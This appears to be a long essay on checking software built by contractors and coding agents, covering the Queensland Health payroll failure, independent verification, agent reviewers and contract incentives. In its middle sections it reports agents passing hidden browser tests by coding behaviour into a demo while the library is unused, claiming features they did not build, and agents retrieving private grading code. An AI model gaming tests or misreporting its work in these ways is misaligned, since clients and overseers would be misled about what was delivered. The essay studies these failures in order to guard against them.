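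Cowan's team validated the system by checking whether realistic pay scenarios produced the right pay. IBM wanted to verify it against IBM's own list of requirements, which Queensland Health had never accepted as complete. An IBM manager agreed at the inquiry that the system would ignore a rule in a staff pay agreement if Queensland Health had not told IBM about it. Chesterman concluded that testing only against IBM's list would have missed very many of the pay faults that the validation tests found.

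Cowan's final report warned that the tests had covered only 60% of the scenarios and that the rest probably contained more faults. It said the state could either delay the launch for a full system test or accept the risk and repair faults after launch. *Evidence of Testing* (Ross, 2013) says the firm recommended against accepting the system.

The system passed because the two sides changed the criteria. In July 2009 they agreed to reclassify some severity 2 faults as severity 3, which helped the project reach the next stage of testing. The last phase began with 11 severity 2 faults outstanding. In December 2009 they changed the contract to state that the system had passed. The new criteria required only that it have no severity 1 faults and a plan for managing the others. Cowan's report in January still listed 26 faults of severity 1 or 2. The state's auditor-general, as quoted by IEEE Spectrum,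 found that the changes had "a significant effect" on whether the project passed.

The state also did not enforce the contract's speed test, which was both a condition and a payment milestone. One step of the payroll run had to finish within six hours but took more than ten. A committee let IBM proceed anyway. Chesterman called this a grave error because enforcing the condition would have given the state a chance to reset the project.

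Repairs could also break parts of the system that had already been tested. IBM ran a full system test in early 2009, but after later changes it tested only the changed parts and those it expected the changes to affect. When Cowan asked for more system testing, an IBM manager replied that it had been signed off and IBM would not go back to it.

The system went live on 14 March 2010. Managers feared that LATTICE would collapse and leave everyone unpaid. One board member also said that delay would cost about A$1 million a month, and many people on the project were exhausted. An expert witness summed up the attitude as "Plan A or die". Chesterman accepted that LATTICE might have been a serious risk, but found that nobody had properly considered alternatives, such as arranging more support for it while the new system was repaired.

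The first pay run went fairly well, partly because it did not involve corrections to earlier pay. Later runs did, and the problems grew. Many staff received too little, too much or nothing. IBM blamed causes outside the software. Chesterman agreed that these played a part, but found that faults in the system had also contributed materially. The inquiry put the cost at about A$1.2 billion over eight years.

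### Building to the test

A supplier can also pass by working to satisfy the test instead of the client's need. If payment depends on passing, work on anything the test does not measure costs the supplier money and earns nothing. Ouchi's warning about unreliable measurements applies here, but even a reliable test covers only part of what the client wants.

Unlike contractors, coding agents aren't paid, but they often keep editing until the tests pass, so they too may neglect whatever the tests leave out. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) examines how this affects the delivered software.

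The Microsoft researchers gave agents a table component that the company uses in products such as Office 365 and Teams. Users can sort the table, select rows, resize columns and move around it with the keyboard. The agents had to rebuild it in Angular, a different web framework, as a library that other programs could use. They could read and run the original, so they had a complete specification of how the table should behave.

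The researchers judged the result with 222 tests that operate the table in a web browser. A library does nothing on its own, so the tests ran on a small demo program that was supposed to use the library. The agents could not read the tests. At most, they saw each test's name and whether it passed.

The agents worked under three conditions. In the first, they had no access to the tests, and the researchers later wrote a demo for each library to score it. In the second, agents could run the tests as often as they liked, but their instructions said to use them "as a development aid, not as the goal". The third condition removed this warning and some of the guidance on how to work. Two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent, one running on Claude Opus 4.7 and the other on GPT-5.5, each did three runs per condition, for a total of 18.

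| Condition | Claude: tests passed | Claude: runs with unused or missing library parts | GPT: tests passed | GPT: runs with unused or missing library parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to tests | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Access, with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Access, no warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

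Without the tests, the agents delivered real libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the 222 behaviours. They had checked their work with unit tests that missed much of what happens when a person uses the table. One agent considered trying the table in a browser but decided its unit tests were enough.

When agents had access to the tests, their scores were nearly perfect, except in one GPT run where the agent never used the tests and scored 161. But in seven of the 12 runs, the agent wrote some or all of the tested behaviour directly into the demo, and the matching parts of the library were unused or missing. One GPT agent delivered a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, while its final message listed sorting, selection and resizing among the things it had implemented. Another wrote while working that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", referring to the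 test software.

Agents with access to the tests also skipped other work that the tests did not check. All six runs without access included unit tests written by the agent, but none of the 12 runs with access did.

### What happened when the library was disabled

To confirm that parts of a library were unused, Ma and colleagues disabled them and reran the tests, a technique called ablation. In one comparison, they took a GPT delivery and a Claude delivery that had each passed all 222 tests. They replaced the code that sets column widths in each library with code that does nothing, then reran the 29 column-resizing tests.

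All 29 tests still passed in the GPT delivery, because the demo had its own code for resizing columns. In the Claude delivery, 12 of the 29 tests failed, because its demo depended on the library. Someone who installed the GPT library would get a resizing function that no test had run, even though the delivery had a perfect score.

The researchers also disabled all 12 library parts they had classified as present but unused, and no test result changed. As a control, they disabled three parts that the demos did use, and tests failed each time.

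The comparison between conditions is less clear. Agents without the tests did not deliver a demo, so they could only put the behaviour in the libraries, and the researchers' demos used the libraries by design. This may exaggerate how much access to the tests reduced library use, but it does not explain why eight library parts in the runs with access had no working logic. The study also covers only one task and two agents, which newer models have since surpassed, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

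It is unclear whether the agents knew they were neglecting the request. Ma and colleagues cite the agents' notes about matching the tests as some evidence that they knew, but the agents' confident final messages could also mean that they did not notice the gap. The client needs the same checks in either case.

### Keeping tests hidden

An agent can't tailor its code to tests it knows nothing about, so hidden tests can expose code that works only on the known examples, as the further cases in AgentSWE did. But hiding the tests doesn't ensure that the software is complete. The agents in Ma and colleagues' first condition had no access to the tests and left their libraries unfinished.

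The client then has to tell the agent what to fix. Letting the agent rerun the same tests until they pass recreates the conditions in which agents bypassed the library. They did so even though they saw only the tests' names and results, and the Claude agents ran the tests between 35 and 114 times. The client could instead explain which requirement the software fails to meet and judge the repair with new tests of that requirement.

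The agent must also be unable to access hidden tests. According to OpenAI, in July 2026 some of its agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Telling such an agent not to open a folder would be weak protection. The research team should keep its tests on a machine that the agent cannot access, and copy the finished program there.

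The agent's program could read any files stored beside it during the test. The team should give the program only the input data and block its network access. A separate program can compare the output with the expected answers. The team should send the agent only a description of what failed, because detailed error messages could reveal the answers.

### Other tests and what they miss

A test by a different author can catch a misunderstanding that the programmer would repeat in their own tests. Roy's system only partly achieves this, because the agent that wrote a feature also writes its "test card". The card lists exact commands and expected results, including at least one bad input that the software must reject. A new agent, which knows nothing about the code and may not edit it, then follows the card in a clean copy of the project. Roy uses the weakest available model for this, because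 a stronger one might work around missing instructions.

This procedure would probably have caught the service that failed every job, since the card has to show a user getting a result. It would be less useful against the dropped timeouts, because the first agent still chooses the expected results and could write a card in which dropping the timeouts is correct. Somebody who works from the team's written rules should choose the expected results instead.

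End-to-end tests run the whole program and check its effect on something outside the code. Roy's tests for a toolkit that makes financial transactions carry out a transaction on a copy of a blockchain (a shared record of accounts) and compare the balances before and after. This comparison catches a program that reports success when no money has moved. However, end-to-end tests show only that a behaviour exists, not which code produces it. Ma and colleagues' browser tests also ran the whole program, and agents passed them without using the library.

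*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a smaller example. Programs often hold text back and write it out in batches, and a "flush" command forces them to write it immediately. An agent had to repair a flush command that did nothing. The agent made every ordinary write flush automatically but left the command broken. The official test wrote some text, gave the command, wrote more text and then checked whether a flush had happened at any point. The patch passed because the ordinary writes had caused flushes.

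The patch failed when Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before giving the command. It also caused a crash with some outputs that had worked before. The agent used Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small model. A stronger one might have interpreted the request correctly, but the test would be flawed whichever model wrote the code.

A structural audit checks how the code produces its result. Ablation is a quick form of structural audit that the research team could use. For example, after carefully reading the function that calculates success rates, the team could temporarily make it return 50% every time and redraw the main figure. If the figure does not show 50% for both methods, its numbers come from other code, which the team may not have read. If it does, the figure uses the function, but the function's original calculation could still be wrong.

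### Testing an analysis with no known answer

The team does not know the true result of its experiment, but it can test the program on inputs for which it knows the right answer.

One method is to plant an effect by replacing methods A and B with two simple stand-ins whose behaviour the team controls. Stand-in A solves 300 of the 500 problems and gives wrong answers to the rest. Stand-in B also solves 300, but gives wrong answers to 140 and runs past the time limit on 60. The program should report 60% for both. If it drops the timeouts, it will report 300 out of 440, or 68%, for B. The stand-ins go through the same code as the real methods, so this tests the whole path from the first trial to the figure.

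The team should repeat the test with a real difference in each direction. If B solves 350 problems and A solves 300, the program should report B ahead by ten percentage points, and it should report A ahead when the numbers are reversed. This would catch swapped labels, which a test with equal success rates would miss. The team can choose new numbers after every repair so the agent cannot write the expected answer into the code.

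Roy's experience with planted errors suggests why new examples matter. Roy's second system produces trading signals, and bad signals planted among the real ones test its quality checks. For more than 70 rounds, the checks caught only a third of the planted signals that were accurate but stale or otherwise of little value. Adding fixed rules for the kinds of signal they missed raised the catch rate to 100%. However, because the rules came from failures on planted examples, they may work less well on kinds of stale signal that nobody has planted.

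The team can also shuffle the labels. For each problem, they toss a coin to decide whether to swap A's and B's results, then run the analysis on the altered data. Any remaining difference between the methods is due to chance. The team repeats this 1,000 times and counts how often the program reports a significant difference at the usual threshold of 0.05.

In the earlier example, where timeouts counted as failures, the methods gave different results on 30 problems. The expected count depends on which statistical test the program uses.

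| What the program does | Expected significant results in 1,000 shuffles |
|---|---|
| Uses a paired, two-sided test, as the team specified | About 43 |
| Sees which method is ahead, then uses a one-sided test in its favour | About 99 |
| Treats the two sets of results as unrelated | 0 |

A correct program would flag a split of 21 to 9 or more uneven, which happens by chance 4.3% of the time. Choosing the test's direction after seeing the data would also make a 20 to 10 split significant and more than double the false alarms. A test that ignores the pairing would miss even a 30 to 0 split. Shuffling also lets the team check the analysis on its real data before anyone sees the real result.

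Shuffled labels would not reveal the dropped timeouts. The coin tosses assign about half of the timeouts to each method, so dropping them affects both methods similarly. The team therefore needs the planted effects as well.

The team can also rerun the analysis on published data from a similar experiment, preferably one whose results other researchers have reproduced. Real data contain oddities that the team might not think to plant, such as duplicate rows or several codes for a missing value. If the results don't match, the program may be wrong, or the original researchers may have used different rules. A match is little evidence that the program correctly applies rules that the published data did not require. For example, if no trial timed out, the rerun does not test how the program handles timeouts. The team should not tell the agent which data set will be used, since the model may have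 seen the published results in training.

The team should write down its pass mark before delivery. For instance, any fault that changes a number in the paper could count as severity 2, with no downgrading allowed to meet a submission deadline. After each repair, the team should rerun all the tests, including those for parts that the agent says it did not change. Queensland Health's contractor avoided repeating its full system test, but the team could rerun its tests with little effort.

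## Independent checking

Clients hire outside checkers because a vendor's own testers share the programmers' assumptions and deadlines, and because the client may have nobody who can judge the code. Engineers call this practice independent verification and validation (IV&V), since the checkers normally do both. It only helps if the client acts on the findings. Queensland Health had an outside firm test its payroll system, then launched the system despite being told it was not ready.

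### Three parts of independence

The engineering standard IEEE 1012 divides independence into three parts. Arthur and Nance (2000), in *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, quote the definitions from its 1998 edition.

| Part | What it requires | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | People who did not develop the software form their own understanding of the problem | Errors that people overlook when they are too close to the solution |
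| Managerial | A separate organisation chooses what to check, how and when, and reports its findings freely | A developer who steers the check or softens the report |
| Financial | Someone outside the developer's organisation controls the checkers' budget | Money running out, or moving elsewhere, before the check ends |

Technical independence extends to tools. A faulty compiler can hide the same error from both the developers and the checkers, so the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* (1993) advises checkers to test any tool they share with the developers.

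The US Navy had all three parts on its Trident submarine programme, where one naval laboratory wrote the software and another checked it. Other buyers accept less independence. In the weakest arrangement that the National Academies describe, the checkers belong to the developer's team, use its checklists and attend its meetings. They can report a problem the same day, but they may also go along with a bad group decision. However, the US Air Force found that the further its checkers were from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the developers.

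### What NASA got for its money

NASA set up its programme for independently checking software after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A review two years later found that the company that wrote the shuttle's software had also verified it, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014). NASA's current rule, *SWE-141*, requires independent checking for human spaceflight projects, projects costing more than $1 billion and some smaller high-priority projects. The checkers may not belong to a company associated with the developer. In 2014 NASA selected 17 projects for checking but had money for only 13.

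The most detailed evidence comes from the space shuttle. *Defect evolution in a product line environment* (Zelkowitz and Rus, 2004) examines the issues that independent checkers raised between 1988 and 1999. The checkers rarely ran the software themselves and mostly studied requirements, code and the results of the developer's own tests. Of 164 relatively serious issues, 80 led to actual or planned changes in the software, and 13 of those could have endangered a mission. Another 64 turned out not to be defects. In the last years of that period, the checking cost about 3% of the annual budget for developing and assuring the software.

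Nine faults of the most severe kind had flown on shuttle missions in software written before 1988. Only one flew afterwards, in code that never ran. NASA improved other things in the same years, so the drop cannot all be credited to the checkers. NASA's IV&V facility also paid for the study. The 13 dangerous defects are stronger evidence, because the outside checkers found them even though the developer had its own separate verification group.

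An earlier trial at NASA went much worse. In *Methodology Evaluation*, Page compared two satellite-support projects that had an independent team with two that did not. The independent team's work took 16–18% of the development effort. The share of errors that came from misunderstood or ambiguous requirements fell by 84–90%. Yet the finished software had no fewer errors in operation, and the checked projects cost about 85% more per line of code. Dealing with the extra team slowed the developers down, and Page called the experiment "a management headache".

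Four projects are too few to support a firm conclusion, and Page admits that the team made many mistakes in its first attempt. The checkers also came from the same contractor as the developers, so this was not a test of full independence. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* describes a small experiment, also funded by NASA, with a more favourable result. Two groups worked from the same requirements, and the one with independent checkers found errors earlier, fixed them faster and produced more robust software. However, there was only one group of each kind, so the better result could have come from better programmers.

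Claims that independent checking pays for itself deserve some suspicion. Arthur and Nance, who advocate it, cite an estimate that it adds 10–18% to development costs. They cite another that savings recover 92–180% of its cost if the checkers start at the requirements stage, but only 20–28% if they start at the coding stage. NASA once claimed a benefit of $1.6 billion from a single year's checking. *Rocket science and big money* points out that this figure was the $19 million NASA spent on the service multiplied by an assumed return of 83 to 1.

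Independent checking seems justified where one missed defect could destroy a spacecraft, but doubtful where someone can repair the software the next morning. Starting early also looks worthwhile, since even Page's disappointing trial removed most of the confusion about requirements. The research team could get some of this benefit with little effort by asking a colleague outside the experiment to read its rules on timeouts and exclusions before the agent writes any code.

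### When two checkers miss the same defects

Suppose a program has 100 defects and each of two checkers misses 30 of them. If their misses are unrelated, the second checker also misses 30% of the 30 that got past the first, so 9 defects escape both:

0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09

Now suppose the second checker misses 60% of what the first missed:

0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18

Twice as many defects escape. The second checker still removes 12 defects, but the client was counting on 21.

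The checkers do not have to talk to each other for this to happen. It is enough that some defects are hard for everyone. Suppose 20 of the 100 defects are so subtle that any checker misses them 90% of the time, and any checker misses the other 80 only 15% of the time. Each checker then misses 18 subtle defects and 12 ordinary ones, or 30 in all. Both miss about 16 of the subtle ones and 2 of the ordinary ones, which gives the 18% above. Adding more checkers helps less and less:

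| Number of checkers | Defects that escape all of them, if misses are unrelated | Defects that escape all of them, if 20% are hard for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 18% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 10 | Under 0.001% | 7% |

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programmers working separately make unrelated errors. Engineers had proposed making critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. This works only if the programs seldom fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, then ran each version on a million inputs.

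Six of the programs never failed, and every one was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as unrelated errors would have produced. Some of the students had made the same mistakes in the geometry. The result comes from students working on one problem, and it concerns writing programs rather than checking them. It still undermines the assumption that people who work apart will make different mistakes.

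In the research team's case, the dropped timeouts are probably a subtle defect of this kind. Removing incomplete rows is so common that a second reader may not see it as a decision.

### Mistakes that agents build on

Different coding agents also fail in the same places. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten models on BOBA-Bench, a benchmark they made from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. It has 280 chains of 20 requests. The agent starts each request in a new conversation, working on the code left by the previous request. Hidden tests grade the code after every request, but the agent never learns the result. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes all the tests.

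On average, the agents completed 51% of chains. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 67%, and the weakest, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 39%. All ten models failed on their first attempt at the same 45 or so chains, 16% of the benchmark. If their failures had been unrelated, there would have been fewer than one such chain. All ten completed another 16%. The stronger models completed more of the requests rather than different ones, so a second agent from another company may well miss what the first one missed.

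The 51% is well below the 95% of requests that agents completed one at a time. Part of the drop is arithmetic, since an agent that gets each request right 95% of the time will get 20 in a row right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Agents also repaired only 14–33% of the tests that failed, and a request that followed a mistake was about twice as likely to fail as one that started from sound code.

This could have been because agents write code that is hard to build on, or because nobody had caught the mistake in it. To separate these explanations, Cuadron and Gupta varied who had written the existing code and whether it had passed the hidden tests.

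| Existing code | Author | Passed the hidden tests? | Success on the next request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project's own code | Human developers | Yes | Baseline |
| Code from an agent that retried until it passed | The same agent | Yes | 1 percentage point lower on average, and at most 4 lower for any model |
| Code with a mistake the agent had not noticed | The same agent | No | 9–19 points lower |

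The last row is hard to interpret because difficult requests tend to follow one another in a project, so a request that comes after a failure is likely to be difficult anyway. The 9–19 point range adjusts for this by comparing the same requests on the developers' code. Without that adjustment, the gap averaged 18 points. Once code had passed, who wrote it made little difference to whether the next request succeeded. The tests do not measure whether a person could read or maintain the code.

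### What one outside message achieves

Cuadron and Gupta then added a deliberately minimal check. After each failed request, the agent received a message that verification had failed, with no explanation, and had one chance to repair the code. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%, and individual models gained between 1 and 22 points. Restarting the agent on the same code without the message did not help, so the gain came from the message and not from a fresh look at the code.

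A more informative message would help more, since naming the failing tests once helped about as much as repeating the bare message for three rounds. Agents fixing one problem blindly also sometimes broke something else, and the share of chains in which a passing test began to fail rose by 3–9 percentage points.

The messages in the main experiment were always right because they came from the hidden tests, but a client's checker will raise some false alarms and miss some faults. False alarms were fairly harmless. When the researchers rejected one correct submission in ten at random, completion fell by at most two points. They did not run the same experiment with missed faults, which seem the bigger worry because the agent then carries on as though its work were correct.

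The research team's 100 pull requests form a much longer chain. If pull request 12 adds the function that reads the measured times, the team should check that function before the agent writes anything that uses it. A message saying only "this is wrong" would be worth sending even if the team could not yet say why.

### Agents as reviewers

A second agent could save people's time by doing the checking, but the ten models that Cuadron and Gupta tested as reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each model judged 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them right and half wrong. For each wrong piece, the set included a correct one written by the same model in another attempt at the same request.

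Seven models were too lenient and accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. OpenAI's three models were too strict and rejected 41–58% of the correct code. Suppose two of the research team's 100 changes are wrong. A lenient reviewer that accepts 85% of wrong code would let both through about 72% of the time. A strict reviewer that matched the best model at telling wrong changes from correct ones might reject 65% of the wrong changes and 50% of the correct ones. The team would then get back about 50 rejected changes, 49 of which would be correct.

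This test was hard because an agent had already finished every piece of wrong code and submitted it as correct, so the careless slips were mostly gone. Reviewers would presumably do better on ordinary drafts. They also do better when they have something specific to check the work against. For example, the detector that Yang, He and colleagues built could compare each claim in an agent's report with the record of the work. An AI reviewer is more likely to succeed if it checks the analysis code against a written rule on timeouts than if it is asked whether the code is correct.

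AI reviewers are already common on public projects. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, compared agents' pull requests that had received comments but no formal verdict. Projects merged 127 of 281 (45%) when only AI tools had commented, compared with 804 of 1,176 (68%) when only people had. A larger share of the AI-reviewed pull requests were still open, but the gap remains when open pull requests are excluded from both groups, at 56% against 76%.

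The merge rates do not show that the AI reviews were worse. Merging is the project's decision, and a reviewer can make it less likely by finding a serious fault or more likely by carelessly approving everything. People may also choose to comment on changes they already want and leave the unpromising ones to the tools. Some of the AI reviewers were security scanners, which may comment only when they find something suspicious. One scanner had commented on 36 of the 98 AI-reviewed pull requests that projects closed without merging.

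Chowdhury and colleagues also report that in 60% of those 98, at most 30% of the AI comments raised an important problem, and they suggest that noise leads to abandonment. But they did not analyse the AI comments on merged pull requests in the same way, so those may have been just as noisy. To learn whether AI review catches defects, someone would have to plant known faults, as the Bosch study did, or follow the merged code until its faults appeared.

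### Who is responsible in a team of agents

Adding reviewers can also make everyone less careful. People in a group tend to do less about a problem because they assume somebody else will deal with it, which is called diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) reports a version of this among AI agents. On software and consulting tasks, teams of agents could behave less safely than a single agent, largely because each member checked less and was more willing to ignore a problem or pass it on. Letting the agents chat as a group or criticise each other's work did not reliably fix this. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the rest.

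Enoiu (2026), in *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing*, gives an invented example of how two agents can leave a gap in testing. After a change to an industrial control system, one agent writes new tests and asks a second to check how the inputs interact. The second reports no failures but has covered only simple cases, so an important combination of inputs remains untested even though both reports look reassuring.

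The healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied had several layers of independent checking. A separate agent that had not seen the builder's conversation reviewed each change before the operator tried it. Other new agents occasionally audited larger parts of the system. For difficult decisions, the operator put the same question to models from several companies, none of which saw the others' answers. The everyday reviewers and the builder were all Anthropic's Claude models, so the reviewers may have shared the builder's blind spots.

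Some of the checks then needed to be checked themselves. One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so it would have shown 100% if 90 checks had passed and ten had never run. In the worst incident, a monitor misclassified a legitimate long-running job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform. If the monitor had only reported the fault to a person, that person could have investigated before attempting a repair.

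The operator learned to distrust passing tests, so when she added a test for a fault, she had the fault recreated on purpose to see whether the test would fail. Ferris and Bonilla also compared her checks with four public security references that nobody had consulted when writing the checks, and found that existing checks covered 69 of 84 items. That is good coverage for someone without formal training in software, although it does not show that the platform was secure. Agents could propose lasting project rules, but only she could approve them, and the agents had no access to the live data. The study covers one case with no comparison, and its evidence comes partly from interviews with the person who designed the process.

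The three parts of independence carry over to agents fairly well. Starting a reviewer in a new session gives it some technical independence, and using another company's model may add a little more. Managerial independence is easier to lose by accident. If the builder starts its own reviewer, tells it what to read and receives the report, the client has the weakest arrangement the National Academies describe. The client should choose the reviewer's task and get its findings directly. Agents have no budgets of their own, but someone other than the agent under review should decide how long each may run.

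### A second calculation for the experiment

The research team could ask a second agent to calculate the main result from scratch. This agent would get the team's written rules and the raw record of all 1,000 trials, but not the first agent's code, tests or summary. If the first program gives 66% for method B and the second gives 58%, the team knows something is wrong and where to start looking.

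Agreement is less informative. Suppose each agent has a 30% chance of dropping the timeouts, and neither makes any other mistake. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are wrong is therefore

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) = 16%

If the second agent makes the mistake in 60% of the cases where the first does, both are wrong 18% of the time and both are right 58% of the time. An agreed answer then has a 24% chance of being wrong, which is not much better than the 30% the team started with.

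Somebody should also read the code that produces the raw record, because two correct calculations from the same bad data will give the same wrong figure. For the main figure, the best second checker may be a team member with a spreadsheet. Counting B's 290 successes and dividing by 500 takes a few minutes, and the team member knows why the timeouts belong in the total.

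## Contracts, incentives and liability

Reviewers and testers look for faults after they are made. Payment terms can give a vendor a reason to prevent or repair faults, including some in code the client will never read, but only if the vendor expects to lose money for poor work.

### Who pays when the work takes longer

Suppose the research team hires a human vendor instead of an agent. The vendor expects the program to take 400 hours and pays $40 an hour in wages and overheads. It offers a fixed price of $24,000 or an hourly rate of $50.

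| Hours the work takes | Fixed price: client pays | Fixed price: vendor's profit | Hourly: client pays | Hourly: vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $24,000 | $12,000 | $15,000 | $3,000 |
| 400 | $24,000 | $8,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| 600 | $24,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $6,000 |

Each extra hour costs the vendor $40 under the fixed price and earns it $10 under the hourly rate. If a programmer notices that the program mishandles timeouts and spends 20 hours fixing it, the vendor loses $800 under the fixed price and gains $200 under the hourly rate. A vendor with a fixed price is therefore tempted to skimp on anything the client won't notice and to treat doubtful requests as out of scope. A vendor that bills by the hour is tempted to add features, redo work and prolong the project. It may also save its best people for fixed-price projects, where mistakes would cost it more.

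Under a fixed price, a warranty gives the vendor more reason to fix faults before delivery, because it must repair any reported afterwards at its own expense. Suppose a fault takes 4 hours ($160) to find and fix before delivery and 20 hours ($800) afterwards. A vendor that cared only about money would fix it early if the client had more than a 20% chance of noticing it. It would therefore fix a crash, which the client would probably notice, and ignore the dropped timeouts, which the client probably wouldn't. The warranty is worth most to a client that is good at finding faults.

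### What happened in practice

Much of the evidence on contract types comes from Indian vendors' records. *Contracts in Offshore Software Development* (Gopal, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2003) examined 93 offshore projects by one leading vendor. The client and vendor tended to choose time-and-materials contracts when requirements were uncertain, the project was large or there might be a shortage of skilled staff. The vendor's reputation can also affect the choice. On average, the vendor made more profit under time-and-materials contracts.

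*On Vendor Preferences for Contract Types in Offshore Software Projects*, a later analysis of 93 projects, found that a fixed price suited the vendor better than time and materials for larger and longer projects with bigger teams. The paper's explanation is that a vendor knows its own abilities better than the client does and can profit from this when it sets a price. Time and materials suited the vendor better when staff were likely to leave.

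Gopal and Koka (2010), in *The Role of Contracts on Quality and Returns to Quality*, found that quality was higher under fixed-price contracts in 100 projects, the opposite of what the simple calculation above suggests. They attribute this to more efficient development and to the vendor assigning better-trained people. Higher quality was associated with higher profit margins only under a fixed price. This makes sense if most faults are found before the vendor finishes the project, since the vendor then pays for its own rework.

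Gopal and Koka (2012) also studied goodwill between client and vendor, in *The Asymmetric Benefits of Relational Flexibility*. They measured how flexible the two sides had been about payment, warranties, testing, disputes and project management in 105 projects, 61 with a fixed price and 44 billed for time and materials. Greater flexibility was associated with higher quality only under time and materials, and with higher vendor profit only under a fixed price. They interpret this to mean that flexibility helps whichever side bears more of the risk. For example, a client that pays by the hour might get better people than the contract requires.

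Each of these studies used a single Indian vendor, possibly the same one, so the results may reflect how one firm assigned its staff. An earlier version of the 2012 paper, *The Asymmetric Benefits of Relational Governance*, describes a Bangalore firm with about 5,000 employees, whose managers rated the quality of the work. Among the 46 projects with defect counts, those with more defects tended to get lower ratings, so the ratings did reflect quality to some extent. But a vendor's manager may still give a high rating to software that the client finds disappointing.

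*A Survey on the Characteristics of Projects with Success* (Jørgensen, 2016) suggests that clients' experience is different. It asked 63 Norwegian software professionals, from both clients and vendors, about their last completed project. Fixed-price projects were less successful at delivering benefits to the client, and finishing on time, on budget and with the specified functions was a poor indicator of those benefits. The two results may be compatible, because a vendor with a fixed price has good reason to build the specification well and to resist changing it when the client learns that it needs something else. The software could then pass verification because it meets the specification, but fail validation because it doesn't meet the client's needs.

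All of these studies compare projects whose contract type someone had chosen for a reason. Jørgensen and Grov (2021) instead ran an experiment in which they randomly assigned 36 qualified freelancers to bid either by the hour or at a fixed price, and accepted eight bids of each kind. Sixteen projects are too few to settle much, but the hourly ones seem to have cost less, with no improvement in the process or the software.

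The evidence does not favour one contract for all work. A fixed price seems reasonable when the client can say exactly what it wants, and it is also often suitable for simple projects in the theoretical model from *Design and Analysis of Contracts for Software Outsourcing*. The research team expects to learn as it goes, so it would probably do better to pay a human vendor by the hour and supervise closely.

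### Rewarding only what can be measured

A client can also tie payment to measures such as cost savings, response times or defect counts. But a vendor's time is limited, and effort spent on what the client measures may take time away from work the client cares about but cannot measure. Xerox's contract with its vendor EDS had detailed measures for many goals but none for some less tangible ones, and some years later Xerox felt that EDS had neglected those.

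Fitoussi and Gurbaxani (2012), in *IT Outsourcing Contracts and Performance Measurement*, analyse the problem with a standard economic model of an agent who has several tasks. A simplified version has three quantities:

- k is the amount of effort the vendor takes away from quality for each extra dollar it saves the client.
- g is what a unit of that effort is worth to the client, in dollars.
- a is the share of each saved dollar that the client pays the vendor as a reward.

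The client can measure savings but not quality. An extra dollar of savings costs it g × k in lost quality, so the saving is really worth only 1 − g × k. The best reward matches that value:

a = 1 − g × k

Suppose k is 0.5. If the client places no value on quality (g = 0), it should let the vendor keep all of each dollar saved. If g is 1, the best reward is 50 cents per dollar saved. If g is 2, the client should pay no reward for savings, even though it can measure them perfectly. In the full model, the best reward is lower still when the measure is noisy and the vendor dislikes risk. The conclusion would change if saving money made quality easier to achieve.

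Fitoussi and Gurbaxani compared the model with 55 contracts from a 2005 survey of 42 large firms. As the model predicts, clients were less likely to measure cost savings when quality mattered more to them relative to cost. Contracts that put more weight on quality also had almost two more performance measures. But clients whose contracts had more measures were less satisfied with the quality they got.

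One explanation is that extra measures stop a vendor from gaming any single one. A vendor judged only on speed can take shortcuts. Once the client also measures users' satisfaction, the vendor has to slow down, so its score for speed falls even if the service improves overall. But clients may also write more measures into contracts they expect to go badly. Fitoussi and Gurbaxani acknowledge that they cannot tell cause from correlation, and only 14% of the firms they approached took part.

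### What remains when the supplier is an agent

A coding agent can't lose wages or pay a penalty. Its client usually pays the provider, the company that runs the model, by usage or by subscription. Usage fees resemble a time-and-materials contract because the client also pays for failed attempts and detours. If an attempt costs $6 and succeeds 60% of the time, the client pays an average of $10 per success, and someone still has to identify the failures. A flat subscription reverses the provider's incentive, because the provider keeps more of the fee when the agent does less.

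These interests can affect how a provider prices and trains its models, but nobody at the provider decides to prolong the research team's analysis, as a project manager at a vendor might. The team also can't write a contract clause that makes the agent try harder on a particular pull request.

A provider could instead charge for each change the client accepts and bear the cost of failed attempts, which would be close to a fixed price. This would also reward the provider for training models to get changes accepted, which isn't the same as training them to be correct unless the client's checks are good. Agents already tailor their code to tests they can see, even when no money is at stake.

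Another idea borrowed from outsourcing is the service-level agreement, in which a supplier promises to meet measurable standards. *AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) proposes a computer-readable language for writing such agreements for AI agents. Each condition compares a measure with a threshold. In the paper's example, the agent must begin its answers within an average of one second over the last ten messages. The language can also record how uncertain a measurement is and track whether an agent's performance is drifting.

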